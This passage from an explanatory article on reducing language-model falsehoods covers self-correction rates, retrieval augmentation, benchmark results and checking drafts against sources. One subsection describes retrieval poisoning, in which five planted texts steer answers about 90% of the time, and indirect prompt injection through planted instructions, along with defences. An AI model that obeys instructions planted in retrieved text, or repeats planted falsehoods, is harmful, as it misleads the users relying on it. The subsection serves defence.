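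If *γ* is zero and *c* is above zero, the steady state is zero, and the falsehood rate after *t* passes is *f*₀(1 − *c*)ᵗ. A correction rate of 40% therefore lowers the falsehood rate from 20% to 12%, 7.2% and 4.3% over three passes. With the same correction rate and a corruption rate *γ* of 1%, the falsehood rate settles at 2.4% instead.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this law in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using accuracy instead of falsehood. Their "confidence level" is the chance that a right answer stays right, or 1 − *γ*, and their "critique score" is *c*. Accuracy converges to *c*/(*c* + *γ*), which is 1 − *f*\*. They call this limit an upper bound, although accuracy that starts above it falls towards it.

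They tested the law on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several small open ones, and eight benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming, general knowledge and reading comprehension. They ran only some of the 64 possible combinations. In each round, the model received only the question and its latest answer. The researchers estimated both rates from a single round, predicted the next five, and plotted the predictions against the actual results. The curves are close, but the paper doesn't report the average error.

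A more demanding test planted the initial answers so that Llama 3 8B started at an accuracy of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Its accuracy converged to the same value from all six starting points. In another test, Yang and colleagues used the answer key to freeze each answer once it was right, which makes *γ* zero, and accuracy rose towards 100%, well past the limit for ordinary self-correction. They also reproduced a known failure with the prompt "Are you sure?", which led Llama 3 8B to change so many right answers on arithmetic problems that its accuracy fell round by round towards a steady state below its initial accuracy.

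All of these experiments tested self-correction. Yang and colleagues leave external correction to future work. The reasons to doubt that the law applies there concern its main assumption, that *c* and *γ* stay constant.

### Why later passes gain less

Some errors are easier to correct than others, and the easy ones go first. Suppose that half of the 200 wrong answers in a set of 1,000 concern facts that appear in no source the editor can reach, so she never corrects them, and that she corrects 80% of the other half. Her correction rate on the first pass is 40%, as before, and she still spoils 5% of the right answers. If she can fix 80% of the ones she spoils, the passes go like this:

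| Pass | *c* on this pass | Falsehood rate after it | Prediction with constant *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 28% | 15.3% | 12.6% |

The rate settles at 15.3% instead of 11.1%, and nearly all the improvement comes from the first pass. Testing a single pass could not have shown this, because the average correction rate is the same in both cases.

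There is evidence that errors do differ in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repeatedly repairing their own Python and Java programs, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one only 16.7%, and suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. If so, correction has less to offer developers who switch to a better model, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and each is harder to fix.

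Yang and colleagues checked whether the rates drifted, and for Llama 3 8B they stayed nearly constant over the rounds. This could happen even if questions differ greatly, because newly spoiled answers, which the model had just gotten right, replace the easy errors it corrects. Near the steady state, the mixture of easy and hard errors therefore hardly changes.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared how models and people revise. Five models and a group of crowdworkers answered the same questions, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. On a multiple-choice task about mathematical reasoning, the people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. When the task was to infer a film rating from a review, the people's squared error fell by 18%, while every model's rose by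 5% to 29%. These losses were partly caused by the prompt's wording, which asked for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer. Asking the models to revise only if they found a specific error reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

On the mathematical task, the five models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, depending on the model. The break-even rule shows why this could still produce no gain. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, had about 18 right answers for every wrong one. Each right answer it changed became wrong, while changing a wrong answer helps only if the new one is right.

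Tao and colleagues then let models continue for up to five passes, revising their own answers, combining several of their own attempts or drawing on other models. In every arrangement, passes after the first revision added almost nothing. That could mean that *c* falls sharply once the easy errors are gone. But constant rates can give the same result if *c* + *γ* is large, because the falsehood rate then reaches the steady state almost at once, or if the model started close to the steady state. Telling these explanations apart would take separate counts of corrections and corruptions for each pass. Either way, a team's money is better spent on new information than on more passes.

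More passes can also do harm. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models check their current answer and try again if they judged it wrong. Over repeated rounds this broke more answers than it fixed, because the models often judged right answers wrong and eventually replaced them. The researchers also sampled nine responses at each round and continued only if the model judged any, most or all of them wrong, but broken answers still largely outnumbered fixed ones.

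### Why the rates change between settings

Adding outside material to a correction step can increase both rates, and measuring only one of them would not show this. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 tasks, then asked it to revise the 357 programs that passed their tests. When given only the task and its own program, the model broke 28 of them (7.8%). When also given material that Mistral had written about the task, it broke 100 (28.0%). Eighty-three programs failed only with the extra material and 11 failed only without it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

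The experiment included no failing programs, so it cannot show whether Mistral's material helps overall. Revision with the material broke 72 more programs than revision without it. Llama had failed 603 of the 960 tasks, so the material would have produced a net gain if it had helped to repair more than 72 additional programs. A retrieved document is also extra material, so anyone who adds a search to a correction step should check how it affects answers that were already right.

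Seemingly trivial changes to the prompt can also affect accuracy. In another of Reitich's tests, one model chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 arithmetic problems, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the list raised the correction rate from 26% to 35%, but it also raised the corruption rate from under 2% to over 8%, and accuracy fell slightly. The model had a strong tendency to choose the first answer listed, which had protected the original answers. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded requests to revise the same initial answers to yes/no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average. The neutral wording lowered it least, and pressing the models harder to change their answers produced more new errors than corrections.

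The rates also change with the mixture of questions. Reitich used arithmetic problems of five depths, defined by how many operations were nested inside one another. He measured both rates on a mixture of all five depths and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. His predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mixture of depths, and by 7.1 points when they were all of one depth. Measuring the rates separately at each depth reduced that second error to 3.8 points.

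This is a reason not to take *c* and *γ* from a benchmark and use them for, say, a legal help desk. It is better to measure them on the desk's own questions, separately for the main types of question if there are enough of each, though dividing the test set leaves fewer answers for each estimate. Reitich found that question length was of almost no use for dividing up arithmetic problems from GSM8K, which have no labels for depth.

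The correction rate also depends on who wrote the draft. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in models' own outputs and in users' messages, and tested 14 models on both. The models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. A correction rate from a self-correction study may therefore underestimate the rate when one model checks another's draft. We can infer little from this about the corruption rate, which could also be higher if a model is more willing to change text that isn't its own.

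### Deletions and abstentions

The one-step rule has only two states, right and wrong. If a step can also remove a claim or replace an answer with "I don't know", repeating it may not lead to *f*\*. Suppose a program deletes 30% of the false claims and 3% of the true ones on each pass, and never restores any. Starting from 800 true and 200 false claims, about 590 true and 6 false ones would be left after ten passes. The falsehood rate would have dropped from 20% to under 1% and would keep falling, but more than a quarter of the true claims would be gone, and further passes would eventually delete the rest.

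For such a step, the numbers of true and false claims after each pass are more useful to track than the falsehood rate alone. The editor can then stop when the next pass would remove more true claims per false claim than she is willing to lose. In this example, the first pass removes 60 false claims and 24 true ones, while the tenth removes about 2 false and 18 true.

### Correcting one item many times or many items once

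The steady state applies to text that passes through the same correction step repeatedly, such as an encyclopaedia article that editors keep revising. Most chatbot answers are corrected only once, by a program or a person, before a user reads them. If a help desk's model is wrong 20% of the time and the editor above checks each answer once, 16% of the answers that reach users will be false. The rate will still be 16% next month, because each new answer starts from the model's 20% error rate, not from last month's corrected text.

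Running the editing step for a year does not move the falsehood rate towards 11.1% if each answer is edited only once. To get below 16%, the help desk has to put some or all of its answers through a second pass, improve the editing or use a better model. If it chose half of the answers at random for a second pass, and the rates stayed the same on that pass, the overall falsehood rate would be 14.9%.

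A better model changes the calculation in a way that is easy to overlook. If the help desk switches to one that is wrong 5% of the time and leaves the editing step in place, users will see 7.75% false answers, more than if the desk had dropped the step. Teams should therefore measure *c* and *γ* again whenever they change the model. (If corrected answers go into the documents that the model searches, new answers no longer start afresh, and a later section deals with that case.)

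### How far the law holds for external correction

The evidence that outside information helps is fairly strong. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the studies available in 2024 and concluded that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback. They found no convincing success when prompted models relied on their own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it. Tao and colleagues tested the smallest possible amount of outside information by telling each model only whether its first answer was right. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers, and all five did better than when they revised without help.

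The feedback was less effective at correcting wrong answers. With three options left, random guessing would correct 33% of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17%, apparently because they kept repeating the answer that had just been marked wrong. Most of the benefit for these two models came from a lower *γ*. Llama's rates imply a steady state below 1%, but reaching it would take many rounds, and nobody has shown that Llama would correct another 17% on a second attempt.

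None of these experiments repeated an external correction over many passes and compared the outcome with *f*\*. Reitich used outside help but did not repeat the same step, and Yang, Zhang, and Liu and Meng studied models revising their own answers. The one-step rule and the break-even point are safe to use for retrieval, voting and human editing if the rates come from comparable answers, but the steady state is a hypothesis for all three.

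Some forms of external correction are likely to change little when repeated. A program that looks up each claim in a fixed database and replaces whatever disagrees will have nothing left to change on the second pass, because the database has no new facts and its errors are already in the text. Whatever the values of *c* and *γ*, the falsehood rate stays where the first pass left it, which is 16% in the running example. A search engine that returns the same pages for the same query will behave in much the same way, and an editor who misjudged a claim yesterday will probably judge it the same way today.

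A pass with a different database or another editor brings in new information, but it also has its own *c* and *γ*, so a single pair of rates can't be used in the formula for every pass. The calculation has to be done one pass at a time, using rates measured on text that has already been through the earlier passes.

To find out whether a second pass is worthwhile, a team can score the same items before the first pass, after it and after the second. With the editor's rates, the second pass would correct 40% of the remaining errors if *c* stayed constant, against 30% in the example where the editor could not correct half of the original errors. A test of 1,000 items would leave about 160 errors after the first pass, which is barely enough to distinguish the two rates, so several thousand items would be safer.

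## Retrieving sources before the model answers

Retrieval augmentation acts before a model writes, so there is no draft to correct. It still has a correction rate *c* and a corruption rate *γ*, which a tester can measure by asking the same model the same questions with and without retrieved documents. Both rates depend on the search setup.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an electronics shop wants a model to answer customers' questions about products, warranties and returns. Its returns policy gives customers 30 days to return most goods, but an exception further down the page allows only 14 days for opened computers. A customer asks, "How long do I have to send back my new laptop?"

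The shop first has to choose its sources. If it lets the model search the open web, the model can find almost anything, including other shops' policies and out-of-date copies of the shop's own. If it supplies only its current policy documents, the model will have no source for questions about import duty. The model can also repeat any mistake in the chosen documents to customers and cite the document as support.

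A program then splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. Shorter passages are easier to match to a question, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. If the 30-day rule and the 14-day exception end up in different passages, the search may find only the rule. Tables that lose their headings and PDFs that convert badly into text cause similar errors.

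To search the passages, the program needs an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. It is good at finding product codes, but it misses a passage that says "notebook" when the customer wrote "laptop". An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, which a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of how close two such lists, *u* and *v*, are is the cosine of the angle between them:

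similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

An embedding index would connect "notebook" with "laptop" but might confuse two product codes that differ by one digit. Many systems therefore use both.

The next choice is what to search for. The customer didn't say whether she had opened the box, and the answer depends on it. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, traces many failures to searches that rely entirely on the user's first question, which is often underspecified. A model can rewrite the question as a better query, though it may drop a detail or add a wrong one. Some questions need several searches, because each search depends on what the last one found. Older systems search once and then answer, while in newer ones the model reads the results, identifies what is missing and searches again. This can find passages that a single search would miss, but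 Mishra and colleagues warn that an early mistake can carry through the later steps.

The program then ranks the passages and keeps the best few. A passage with a high similarity score is about the same subject as the query but may not contain the answer. The shop's page on laptop repairs could easily outrank the one on returns. Some systems have a second, slower model read the query alongside each leading passage and rank the passages again. Keeping more passages is more likely to include the right one, but Mishra and colleagues note that models often fail to use relevant information in the middle of a long input.

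The judge that Fan and colleagues built for their HalluHard benchmark gives an idea of typical retrieval settings, since it has to look up every claim it checks. It fetches five candidate sources at a time, and if a model decides they aren't enough, the judge searches again, up to five times. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It then splits the text into blocks and uses an embedding model to pick the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.

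Finally, the program gives the model the passages, the question and some instructions. Each passage should include its title and date, or the model may not be able to tell this year's policy from last year's. The instructions usually require a citation after each claim so that a reader can check it, although a model can cite the right page and still misstate its contents. They should also let the model abstain. If the search found only the 30-day rule, the best reply is to ask whether the customer has opened the box, or to say that the documents don't settle the matter. The model will guess if the instruction on abstaining is too loose, and decline questions that the passages do answer if it is too strict.

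### Errors with and without the needed passage

A false answer from such a system can mean that the search missed the needed passage or that the model had it and went wrong anyway. The overall rate combines the two:

falsehood rate = share found × error rate when found + share not found × error rate when not found

Here "found" means that the passages together contain everything needed for a correct answer. For the laptop question, finding only the 30-day rule would not count.

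Suppose the shop tests 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Questions | Wrong without documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed passage found | 800 | 160 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Needed passage not found | 200 | 90 (45%) | 110 (55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 150 (15%) |

The formula gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 4% + 11% = 15%. Retrieval lowered the overall falsehood rate by ten points. But it raised the rate on the 200 questions for which the search failed, because the model relied on irrelevant passages. Those questions now account for 110 of the 150 remaining errors.

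Given this split, the shop would probably gain more from better retrieval than from a better model. Switching to a model that makes half as many mistakes when it has the right passage would lower the falsehood rate only to 13%. Finding the passage for half of the 200 missed questions would lower it to 10%, if the model used the new passages as well as it used the others. The 10% estimate may be optimistic, since passages that are hard to find may also be hard to understand.

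The shop might try to find more of them by giving the model twice as many passages per question. If this raised the share found from 80% to 86% and changed nothing else, the falsehood rate would fall to 12%. But if the longer input also raised the error rate when they are found from 5% to 8.5%, the gain would disappear.

Abstention is the other way to reduce errors when the search fails. Suppose the shop tells the model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer. Of the 200 missed questions, it declines 70 that it would have answered wrongly and 20 that it would have answered correctly. The falsehood rate drops to 8%, and right answers fall from 850 to 830. Most shops would accept that, as long as a person can answer the 90 declined questions.

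To use the formula, someone has to check, for a sample of questions, whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer them. Faithfulness benchmarks can't replace this step. The hallucination leaderboard that the company Vectara has run since 2023, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tests how well models stick to documents they are given. A model could do very well on it and still give false answers in a system with poor search.

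### Short questions and long answers

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, provided some of the first good evidence that retrieval helps. They gave chatbots passages from Wikipedia during conversations about a topic and had people judge the replies. Retrieval cut the share of replies with hallucinated content by more than 60%, though chatbots of that time hallucinated often, which left room for a large reduction.

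Models still made claims that their documents didn't support. RAGTruth is a collection of answers that six older models wrote from passages they were given. Annotators marked every stretch of text that contradicted the passages or added something they didn't contain. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) analysed the 5,767 RAGTruth answers to search questions, and 29.6% of them had at least one marked stretch. The rate differed more than tenfold between GPT-4 (4.4%) and the smallest Llama 2 model (51.2%).

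Retrieval now works very well on short factual questions. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered about 38% of the questions correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues report that its search version reached 90%, and GPT-5 with search has since achieved a nearly perfect score. SimpleQA suits search because each question has one short, undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, so the main difficulty is finding the right page.

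Longer answers about well-documented subjects also contain few errors for search to correct. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate at around 1% without web browsing. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five models on LongFact and FActScore's biographies.

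Real users ask harder and messier questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models:

| Model, with browsing | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

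All four could browse, so web access doesn't explain why o3's rate of incorrect claims was nearly three times that of gpt-5-thinking. gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, so its low rate didn't come from saying much less.

These figures can't show how much browsing contributed, because that would require testing the same model with and without it. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent includes one such comparison, in which o3 did better with browsing than without it on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Models also do substantially better with search than from memory on Google's FACTS benchmark. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google built the benchmark and also makes its top-ranked model, although a private test set and a published method reduce the risk of bias.

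The most informative independent comparison is HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another model generates two follow-up user questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and the judge samples five claims from every response. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited work is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. A programming answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any package, function or argument that doesn't exist.

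| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, with nearly all of the reduction in research and medicine. Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly in programming, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases, but with 600 programming responses and at most 1,500 legal claims per model, both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning helped more than search on the legal questions. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate there fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting.

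The rates are high partly because they count ungrounded claims, and a model without search has to produce its citations from memory. If it makes a true statement about a cancer drug but misremembers the guideline's title, the claim counts as a hallucination. So the fall from 60% to 30% doesn't mean search halved the number of false statements. The questions are also deliberately hard, and newer models have since replaced both models tested. The much lower rates in Wilde and colleagues' test of news questions count only claims that the evidence contradicted.

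The judge seems accurate enough for differences this large. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of contents. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of contents.

Fan and colleagues also recorded, for the research questions, how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim:

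| | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models mostly cited works that exist, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still contained unsupported content. In one of the paper's examples, a claim about SimpleQA cites the right paper but wrongly describes the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the cited paper exists would not catch this error.

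A likely cause is that the models often retrieve only part of a source. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they may have filled in details from an abstract or snippet. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopaedic sources. That probably explains some of the gap between them, so Claude's lower rate may reflect easier sources as well as better reading.

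Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again in later ones. A model uses its earlier answers as input, much as it uses retrieved documents, so it can draw on a false citation from its first answer when it writes the second. As conversations went on, hallucination rates rose in the domains that required citations but fell in programming, where users' questions tend to get narrower.

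### Products for lawyers and news readers

Legal research should suit retrieval well, because publishers own large, carefully edited collections of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised its Lexis+ AI as delivering "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these products on just over 200 legal questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, with no legal database, on 43%. Retrieval from a good collection therefore seems to have helped, though the products may have differed from GPT-4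 in other ways.

A third product, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on 17% of the questions, the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but it was less reliable when it gave a complete answer. It failed to give one to more than 60% of the questions, so more than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinated. The figure for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately, was about 21%.

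A real citation can mislead. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer described the case's standard correctly but was false as a statement of current law. Westlaw's product attributed a made-up sentence to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

Both companies disputed the results. LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its linked citations lead to real documents, and that no generative product could be completely accurate. That is a much weaker promise than many customers would have understood, since an answer can link to a real case and still describe it incorrectly. Thomson Reuters objected that the study's first version had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which it had not designed for general legal research. The researchers then gained access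 to the Westlaw product, which hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI. The company said its own tests, based on how customers used the product, showed about 90% accuracy. That figure and the study's could both be right, because the researchers included questions they expected to be difficult, such as ones with false premises. The products have changed since 2024, so the exact rates are now mostly of historical interest.

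News is harder for retrieval because the right answer can change overnight. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, appeared in 20%. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death.

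The 45% includes poor sourcing and missing context, so it is not a falsehood rate, and broadcasters have a stake in how chatbots use their work. But the sourcing figure is consistent with HalluHard's results. Poor sourcing also matters in practice, because a reader who checks a citation and finds that it supports something else has to start the search again.

### When the passages are insufficient or disagree

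In the shop example, the model did worse with irrelevant passages than with none. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect. The paper calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. A model labelled each question's passages by this definition, and its labels matched human ones about 93% of the time. Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Without passages it usually declined to answer, but passages on the right subject seem to have raised its confidence enough for it to attempt an answer.

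Larger models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, did well when the passages were sufficient, but when they were not, the models too often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2 to 10 percentage points. Relying on the label alone would lose correct answers, since models sometimes answer correctly from memory when the passages are insufficient.

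Fan and colleagues found a related pattern without retrieval when they asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure and others invented. The models gave false answers more often about the obscure works than about the invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain. The researchers suggest that the training data contains some trace of an obscure work, so a guess has some chance of being right. An insufficient passage could have the same effect by giving the model enough to guess from but too little to answer.

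Retrieved documents can also contradict what the model learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and found that models often still gave the original name. A model that did this for a shop would quote the old returns policy after the shop had changed it. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that models can invent names, dates and quantities even when the correct ones are in the retrieved text.

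The opposite mistake, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one from a document, is at least as worrying. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models documents in which the correct answer had been altered, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When a model's own answer was right, it still adopted the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the altered answer was implausible or the model's confidence in its own answer was high.

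By the break-even rule, this can quickly cancel the benefit of retrieval. Suppose retrieval returns a document with a wrong answer for 3% of the questions a model can already answer, and the model adopts that answer 60% of the time. That alone gives a corruption rate *γ* of 1.8%. If the model is wrong on only 5% of questions without documents, retrieval has to correct more than 34% of those errors (19 × 1.8%) to lower the overall error rate.

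No general instruction works in every case, because a model told always to follow the retrieved documents will repeat their errors, and one told to trust its own knowledge will ignore new facts. A shop can reasonably tell the model to follow its documents on returns, because the current document sets the policy. On a medical question, it is safer for the model to report any conflict between the document and other sources.

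Documents can also disagree, often because one is older. Dates help resolve this, but the newest document isn't always the most reliable. A recent blog post, for example, shouldn't override a court's judgment. The people who build the collection can rank types of source in advance and remove superseded versions. If a conflict remains, an answer that gives both versions with their dates is more useful than one that gives only one and doesn't mention the conflict.

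A program that measures how similar an answer is to the retrieved passages can miss these errors. Shen tested this approach on the RAGTruth answers, linking each sentence to passages with similar embeddings. For the Llama 2 models, answers with hallucinations were slightly less connected to the passages than answers without them, as expected, but for GPT-4 they were more connected. GPT-4's answer about cleaning under a laptop's keyboard used wording very close to the passages, and the program gave it a perfect score although annotators had marked a hallucination in it. A false detail in an otherwise faithful paraphrase barely changes the similarity score. A program can instead check the finished draft claim by claim and repair it, though this adds a step.

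### Polluted and planted documents

Some errors in a collection are accidental, including false text that a language model wrote and someone published. Others may be deliberate, because anyone who can add a page to the web, a wiki or a shared folder can plant a false one. The discussion so far has assumed that all errors are accidental.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per target question to collections of millions of documents, and the models gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection, because a model reads only the few passages that rank highest for the question. The researchers wrote each text for a specific question, so five random false pages wouldn't necessarily do the same damage.

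A planted document can also contain instructions, such as an order to recommend a certain product or ignore other sources. Developers call this indirect prompt injection, and training models on such attacks has made them more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on an internal test, which means the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI used the same family of automated attacker in training and in this test, so new kinds of attack may succeed more often.

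This training teaches a model to ignore orders from a web page, but a model that ignored every such order could still repeat a false return period stated on the page. One defence against false content, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. If four passages give 14 days and a planted one gives 90, the planted passage can't influence how the model reads the others. The method fails if the attacker controls most of the top passages, and it is poorly suited to questions whose answer must be pieced together from several documents.

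The shop's simplest protection is to control who can add documents to the collection, and to record where each one came from and who approved it. When a customer reports a wrong answer, the staff can then trace it to a document, remove that document and check what else came from the same source. A system that searches the open web has no such control. It can rank established sites higher and require a second source for important claims, but two pages that copied the same false statement would still meet the second-source requirement.

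## Checking and rewriting a finished draft against sources

A model can have the right passage in its input and still misstate it. Some systems therefore search again after the draft is finished, looking for evidence on each claim in it. This works on text from any model, including one that never searched, and requires no retraining, but it can also introduce errors into claims that were correct.

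### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph for a travel guide:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as part of a world's fair. It stands on the right bank of the Seine. It was the world's tallest structure until the Empire State Building overtook it in 1931. The first member of the public to climb it was a schoolteacher from Lyon.

The second and third sentences are false. The tower is on the left bank, and the Chrysler Building overtook it in 1930.

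A checking program first splits the paragraph into claims and replaces each "it" with the tower's name, so that every claim makes sense alone. Then it searches for evidence on each one. A neutral question such as "Which bank of the Seine is the Eiffel Tower on?" is a safer query than the claim itself, which may bring up pages that repeat the error. A model compares each claim with the passages found and gives a verdict:

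| Claim about the tower | What the passages say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1889 | 1889 | Supported |
| Part of a world's fair | Part of the Paris fair of that year | Supported |
| On the right bank | On the left bank | Contradicted |
| Tallest until the Empire State Building in 1931 | Chrysler Building taller from 1930 | Contradicted |
| First climber a schoolteacher from Lyon | Nothing about the first climber | Unsettled |

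The program can now delete a failed claim, replace it with a sentence from the source, or have a model rewrite it. Deleting the two contradicted claims would leave the guide without the tower's location or its record. A rewrite could keep both sentences and change only "right" to "left", "Empire State" to "Chrysler" and "1931" to "1930".

There is no evidence to use in rewriting the claim about the schoolteacher. A travel guide would lose little by dropping it, but a program that deletes every claim its search can't confirm or refute will also delete true ones.

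Finally, the program checks the revised text. A careless rewrite might name the Chrysler Building but keep 1931, which would replace one false claim with another. The correction can also require changes elsewhere. If a later page said that the tower had held its record for 42 years, that figure would have to become 41.

### RARR and its successors

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) sets out this procedure for the output of any language model. It uses PaLM, a Google language model, to write questions that cover everything in the draft, and a search engine to find web pages that answer them. For each question, PaLM states the answers implied by the draft and by the evidence, and edits the draft only if they differ. In one example, a draft says that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils every 45 minutes. An article gives about two hours, so PaLM changes only that figure.

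The researchers had people judge what share of the sentences the evidence fully supported, and whether each revision completely kept the intent of the original. They compared RARR with EFEC, an editor from 2021 that its developers had trained on Wikipedia text:

| | Supported before | Supported after RARR | Intent kept by RARR | Supported after EFEC | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
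| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning chains | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC's text was better supported largely because EFEC cut so much, often reducing a whole passage to one sentence. RARR kept nearly everything, including claims it had found no evidence for, so more than half of the sentences still lacked support. Gao and colleagues showed that better results were possible by editing 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, which preserved 88% of the text.

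A sentence supported by a source can still be false. In a draft that correctly listed a police drama as airing on NBC from 1988, RARR changed NBC to MeTV because it had found a page advertising reruns there. The wording of the query also affects which sources turn up. For a draft that listed California as the top producer of peaches, a search for that sentence found an article with the same claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that listed South Carolina.

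RARR also had trouble with claims that depend on one another. It correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

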